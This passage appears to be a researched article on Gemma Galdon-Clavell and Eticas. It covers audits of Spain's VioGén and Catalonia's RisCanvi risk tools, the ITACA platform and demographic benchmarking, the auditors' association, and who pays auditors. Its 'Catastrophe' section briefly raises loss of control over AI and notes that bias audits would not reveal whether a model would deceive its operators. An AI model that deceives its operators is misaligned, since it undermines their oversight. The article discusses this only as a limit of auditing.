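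According to the Spanish report, 35% of the women had *not* been told their risk level. The English summary, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGen System*, reverses this, stating that only 35% had been told.

Two other findings rest on research from inside the system. According to a 2014 study, officers left the automatic score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas infers that they had handed the decision to the software, though they may have agreed with most scores. Eticas also says that VioGén assigns only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford. Its source is a 2017 thesis by Juan José López-Ossorio, one of the system's developers, which lists available resources as one of three considerations in setting the thresholds. This supports the concern that budgets influence who counts as at risk, but not the idea of a fixed quota. The share of active cases rated medium or above rose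 from about 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021.

The ministry does not appear to have published a reply to the audit. In July 2024, a New York Times investigation reported that VioGén had rated Lobna Hemid as low-risk before her husband killed her. In January 2025, the ministry launched a new version, VioGén 2, which no longer has the "not appreciated" risk level. Eticas had criticised that level for making women feel that nobody believed them, but others had too, so it is unclear whether the audit influenced the change.

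### RisCanvi

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the terms of a sentence. The full version draws on 43 factors, including education, criminal history and addiction, and rates each risk as low, medium or high. Judges see the result when a prisoner applies for parole. In El Periódico's *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir* (2021), Galdon-Clavell warned that such tools can overestimate how dangerous certain prisoners are, often those from disadvantaged groups, and help keep them in prison.

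Eticas audited RisCanvi from the outside with Irídia, a Catalan human rights organisation. In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews that the auditors interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analysed data on 3,600 people released in 2015. Eticas told her this was the only public dataset available. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* concludes that the tool is neither reliable nor fair. According to its summary, prisoners barely know that RisCanvi exists, staff don't fully understand it, some risk factors are linked to the results in arbitrary ways, and people change fewer than 5% of the results.

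Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist at the University of Barcelona who led RisCanvi's design, replied that the tool helps prevent mistaken releases and has changed substantially since 2015. The point about changes is fair, since Eticas could not test the current version on people released nine years earlier. It is a weaker response to the interviews, which were about how people understand and use the tool.

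A second audit, this time by a firm with access to official data, can be used to check some of the claims. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (January 2024) used records from 2015 to 2020. Its results for the full version of the tool were as follows.

| Risk | AUC | Rated high-risk among those with an incident | Rated high-risk among those without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 48.6% | 12.3% |
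| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 56.1% | 21.5% |
| Breaking the terms of a sentence | 0.64 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Any reoffending | 0.65 | 18.7% | 6.4% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 27.7% | 9.9% |

AUC is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who had an incident above one who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dribia considers RisCanvi's values comparable to those of similar tools abroad. RisCanvi's values are still modest, and at the thresholds in use the full version missed more than 70% of the people who went on to reoffend violently.

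These thresholds keep most of the false alarm rates fairly low, but the tool can still overestimate danger, as Galdon-Clavell warned, because incidents are rare. Dribia puts the rate at roughly 5%. If 5 prisoners in 100 reoffended violently, the tool would rate only one or two of them as high-risk, and about nine of the ten or eleven people with that rating would not reoffend.

Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. Errors were more common for people under 30 on three of the risks, though within the margin Dribia accepted. The shorter screening version did worse, underestimating the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30, and making more errors about reoffending by foreigners. The better data therefore do not fully support Eticas's broad verdict of unfairness, at least for the full version.

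The two audits agree more closely on transparency. Dribia found that the software had no documentation and depended on a single consultant at an outside supplier. It recommended publishing the code, opening anonymised data to researchers and checking for bias at least twice a year. It also trained a newer machine learning model that performed better, and proposed replacing the current model or, failing that, reviewing the thresholds. Andrés Pueyo told Desmarais that those in charge can adjust the balance between the two kinds of error, which makes setting the thresholds both a political and a technical choice.

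Dribia analysed the algorithm's results but not the procedures that staff follow afterwards, and Galdon-Clavell complained to Euronews that nobody was measuring how staff handled the tool's suggestions. The Catalan justice department did not answer Euronews's questions before publication, and it is unclear whether the department has since changed the thresholds or replaced the model.

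## Eticas.ai and the public case on AI risk, 2022 to 2026

While Eticas was auditing Spanish risk scores from the outside, Galdon-Clavell was turning the firm into a software company with a base in the United States. In late 2023 she still ran it as Eticas Consulting, according to *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*, published by the privacy and AI governance body IAPP. An undated biography on an OECD events site uses the same company name and calls the "Algorithmic Audit" its flagship product. By 2024 Mozilla was describing her as founder and CEO of Eticas.ai, a "venture-backed" organisation with a software platform called ITACA.

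She appears to hold the same post in late 2026. *Demographic Benchmarking* (Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez, 2025) lists her in New York City and her two co-authors, also at Eticas, in Madrid and in Cuenca, Ecuador. Mozilla's biography names no investor, and the company's current headcount does not appear to be public. The last known figure, 30 staff, dates from its years of European research.

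Eticas Foundation's *Investigating AI Where It Actually Lives* dates both the American expansion and a new "non-profit venture" to 2023. The Spanish foundation is older, so the date may refer to a separate American body.

Ashoka, which supports social entrepreneurs, made Galdon-Clavell a fellow in 2020. She received a Hispanic Star award at the United Nations in 2023, and in 2024 Mozilla named her one of the entrepreneurs in its Rise25 awards.

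### What ITACA measures

ITACA automates part of the internal audit. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools describes what seems to be the same approach in its entry *Eticas Bias*. The approach uses three sets of data: the data the model was trained on, the data it processes in use, and the final decisions, which may include a person's intervention. An auditor can then see whether a gap between groups was there from the start or appeared later. Measures of accuracy require data on actual outcomes, such as who turned out to be a good hire, but some of the other measures do not.

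The more original part is demographic benchmarking. Ordinary bias tests compare groups within a system's own data, so they miss people who never got into the data at all. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors compare the data with an outside population instead. For each group *i*, Pᵢ is the share they expect and Rᵢ is the share they find:

demographic disparity = Pᵢ − Rᵢ

total disparity = Σ |Pᵢ − Rᵢ|

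normalised disparity = (1/n) Σ |Pᵢ − Rᵢ| / Pᵢ

The total is 0 when the two populations match and can't exceed 200 percentage points. The third formula divides each gap by the group's expected share and averages the results over the n groups, so that small groups count.

The paper's example uses bias audits that employers had to publish under a New York City law on hiring software. The figures below combine men and women and leave Hispanic people out of the racial groups. The totals come from applying the second formula to the paper's 16 groups.

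| | Asian, all candidates | Asian, favourable results | White, all candidates | White, favourable results | Total disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population | 7.1% | – | 54.7% | – | – |
| ADP | 12.8% | 11.7% | 40.7% | 42.3% | 36.1 |
| RippleMatch | 61.0% | 59.5% | 14.8% | 15.0% | 116.5 |
| Sheppard Mullin | 18.0% | 17.7% | 56.9% | 55.9% | 28.9 |

RippleMatch is far from the benchmark, but nearly all of the disparity was there when people applied, and the software barely changed the mix of candidates. Galdon Clavell and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as the kinds of jobs on each platform and who hears about the platform. A high score is therefore a reason to ask who is applying, but it doesn't show that the tool discriminates.

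The paper describes its benchmark census figures as the "active workforce", but the New York counts add up to about 7.3 million people aged 16 and over, which must include many pensioners and students. The comparison had to use the national population because the published audits did not include where the candidates lived.

Normalising helps with a defect in the New York law, which leaves groups below 2% of the data out of its main calculation. But it also makes the result unstable. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women made up 0.03% of RippleMatch's candidates against an expected 0.11%, and that shortfall counts almost as much as the one for white women, who made up 5.2% against an expected 28.1%.

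The company is the only source for several of its larger claims. One is that ITACA was the "first solution" to automate impact analysis. Another is that it finds and corrects problems in large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Demographic Benchmarking* doesn't support that claim because it deals with recommender systems and tests no language model. The abstract also includes a promise of less bias with better performance, but the hiring example trains no model, so it can't show either. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue, and the entry for Eticas Bias has no use cases.

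### A profession for auditors

Galdon-Clavell told IAPP that some clients had bought platforms that were supposed to detect bias, but that Eticas found the platforms did something else. Nobody outside was checking the vendors of such tools. In 2022 she also noticed that policymakers were having similar conversations about AI without talking to each other. She and some colleagues met with them in Barcelona and Brussels, and the policymakers encouraged the group to set up a formal body.

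This became the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA). Its founding is usually dated to November 2022, but IAPP puts it in late 2023, and the auditing firm BABL AI (2023) announced it on 7 December 2023. The earlier date probably refers to the first meetings and the later one to the public launch. Civic Tech Field Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)* (2024) gives the date as 2024 and names seven founders, including Galdon-Clavell, BABL AI's chief executive Shea Brown, and the researchers Rumman Chowdhury and Jacob Metcalf.

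The association's founders planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. Galdon-Clavell also wanted the association to be able to investigate members who broke its standards. In *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*, the journalist Louise Matsakis called the industry "a wild west" with only a handful of reputable firms.

Progress has been slower than the founders' plans suggested. In June 2025 the association supported a two-day meeting in Seville. The programme, Stanford University's *Stanford AI Auditing Conference* (2025), lists sessions on whether auditors need accreditation and whether it should be based on exams or portfolios. Galdon-Clavell gave opening remarks and chaired the closing discussion. The participants then signed a statement, which A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025) reproduces. They conceded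 that the field still lacked consistent terms, professional standards and a consensus on methods, and that there was little agreement on qualifications. They said they would start by defining a "minimum viable audit" for different uses.

By then a group led by Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at the compliance firm A-LIGN, had produced the association's Audit Body of Knowledge. It is unclear whether the association has certified any auditors since.

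### Poor quality, and little reason to improve it

Galdon-Clavell has consistently held a low opinion of the AI in use. La Vanguardia headlined a January 2021 interview with her "La inteligencia artificial es muy poco inteligente" (artificial intelligence is not very intelligent), and El País used the headline "La inteligencia artificial es de muy mala calidad" (artificial intelligence is of very poor quality) in December 2023. She gave a reason for this view at a seminar held between the two, which La Marea's *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021) covers. She said that organisations were using very simple algorithms in very complex areas, and that a system that measures efficiency in a supermarket isn't suitable for a court or a school.

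She added that the complexity people see is "science fiction" for AI. That no longer describes AI's abilities well, because general-purpose models now handle long and complicated work. But it still fits many of the systems she audits, such as VioGén, whose weighted questionnaire did not become subtler when chatbots improved.

"Quality" can also mean more than accuracy. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an American health system's algorithm that predicted patients' future costs to decide who should get extra care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, so the algorithm ranked them as less needy. A closer measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The model predicted costs competently, so an auditor who checked only its accuracy would have passed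 it, even though costs were the wrong thing to predict.

Her fullest recent statement is an interview in Catalunya Europa's *8M*, for an International Women's Day event, most likely in 2026. She argues that companies check for effects that could hurt their business, such as an algorithm that refuses credit to women, but have no incentive to look for slower harms, like the exclusion of women or the erosion of democracy. She had earlier given a similar explanation for why councils did so little to evaluate street cameras.

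She proposes inspecting AI at every stage, with checks during development, trials before release and monitoring afterwards. "We should think of AI like a new medicine," she has said. She had already compared audits with vaccine trials in 2023, and an earlier Forbes interview that Ashoka republished is titled *Make Algorithmic Audits As Ubiquitous As Seatbelts*.

Her emphasis has changed. In 2021 she complained that the EU's ethics reviews came too late. She now says that the GDPR, which relies on checks in advance, produced "legal-compliance theatre", with plenty of documents and little control over what systems do to people. She says Eticas concentrates on impact because developers often can't know what to fix until a system is in use. The two positions are compatible, since she still wants checks both before and after deployment, but she trusts paperwork less than she did. Her criticism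 of the GDPR is slightly awkward because she wrote an audit checklist built largely around its articles.

She has also become more confident about external audits. Eticas's 2023 guide warned that such audits couldn't conclusively assess a whole system. In the Catalunya Europa interview, she says that auditors working with affected people can reach "fairly robust conclusions" and even reproduce a system from the outside. Doing so depends heavily on the data, which were limited in the VioGén audit.

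Galdon-Clavell wants the companies that make the tools to bear "full responsibility" for sexual deepfakes. A few sentences later she asks that they do everything in their power to prevent illegal uses, which is a weaker duty because it would not make a company answer for abuse it could not have stopped. She acknowledges that stopping all abuse would take unacceptable surveillance, but thinks companies could at least identify and block users who keep producing harmful material.

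### Catastrophe

The harms discussed in that interview are lost benefits, unfair credit decisions, harassment and fraud, with no mention of extinction or loss of control over AI. Mozilla's biography calls Galdon-Clavell "a global force in AI safety", but the safety it describes mostly concerns bias, errors and inefficiency. Her work puts present harms first, though she doesn't appear to have argued for that priority against people who fear a catastrophe.

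Some of those people think the danger is close. The AI safety researcher David Krueger said in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that on the current trajectory the end of humanity is "more likely than not". *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a December 2025 interview with the activist Holly Elmore, opens with the simpler argument that individual people have caused catastrophes and a powerful AI would not have human limits. The risk has also become easier to picture now that developers are building systems that act on their own.

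If they are right, impact auditing has a serious gap. Auditors learn from what happens after release, which works when failures are small, frequent and reversible, but a catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. Galdon-Clavell's comparison with medicine partly answers this, because medicines go through trials before they are sold. But a trial only detects the problems it tests for, and comparing outcomes between men and women won't reveal whether a model would deceive its operators.

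The argument from Krueger's camp also has a gap. Krueger's interviewer accepted that doomsday was possible but had yet to see how it would happen, and thought that anyone who wanted to restrict basic freedoms should have to show how. Auditors can at least point to the people a system has already harmed. Neither point settles how to divide attention between present harms and doomsday, and Galdon-Clavell does not seem to have answered Krueger's camp in public.

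### Who pays the auditor?

Demand for audits looked mixed in 2026. The EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July article in the National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In the United States, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to a December Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, says that audits have become the main tool of AI regulation everywhere, and warns that they could become the only one and lose their substance through use.

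Galdon-Clavell both argues for audits and sells them, and the advocacy can be hard to distinguish from the marketing. The Audible podcast episode *Gemma Galdon Clavell PhD on Why Unaudited AI is Bad AI* introduces Eticas.ai as "an AI compliance company" with an automated platform. In their workshop paper, Galdon-Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders warn that existing approaches may end up validating unfair systems, a reasonable concern that is also a criticism of Eticas.ai's competitors.

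The bigger difficulty is that in an internal audit, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants more work a reason to be lenient. Eticas.ai also offers to correct the problems it finds, so it could be auditing its own fixes. There is no evidence that it has done so, but few of its internal audits appear to be public.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in the field, recommends disclosing audits' main findings, reporting harms, involving the people affected and accrediting auditors. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act have rules on auditors' independence, while the AI Act does not. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, told the European AI Fund that private auditors should not dictate the standards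 for bias tests. That objection applies to the IAAA, whose founders include the heads of two auditing firms.

None of this changes who pays for audits, but a proposal in Magaard's *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) comes closer. She counts fewer than twenty published audits by outside parties across the Global South in a decade, and blames a lack of money more than a lack of skill. She proposes that development agencies and foundations, which pay for much of the important AI there, make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. Magaard draws on a decade of audit practice herself, but her proposal would at least stop the owner of a system from controlling the auditor's fee.

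Galdon-Clavell doesn't appear to have answered the point about fees directly. *Demographic Benchmarking* calls auditors "impartial entities". Her checklist requires a public report, and the Seville declaration promises affected communities a part in designing audits, but the declaration has no rule on fees or on auditing one's own corrections. The foundation's external audits avoid the problem of the paying client, but they have much poorer data to work with.

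Insurance might supply a different kind of pressure. Armilla's *From Audit to Insurance* announces a partnership between Eticas and Armilla, which arranges cover for AI risks. An insurer could lose money by relying on a lenient audit, so it has a reason to want a strict one. But it also wants to sell policies, and Eticas would gain if insurers required an audit for cover.
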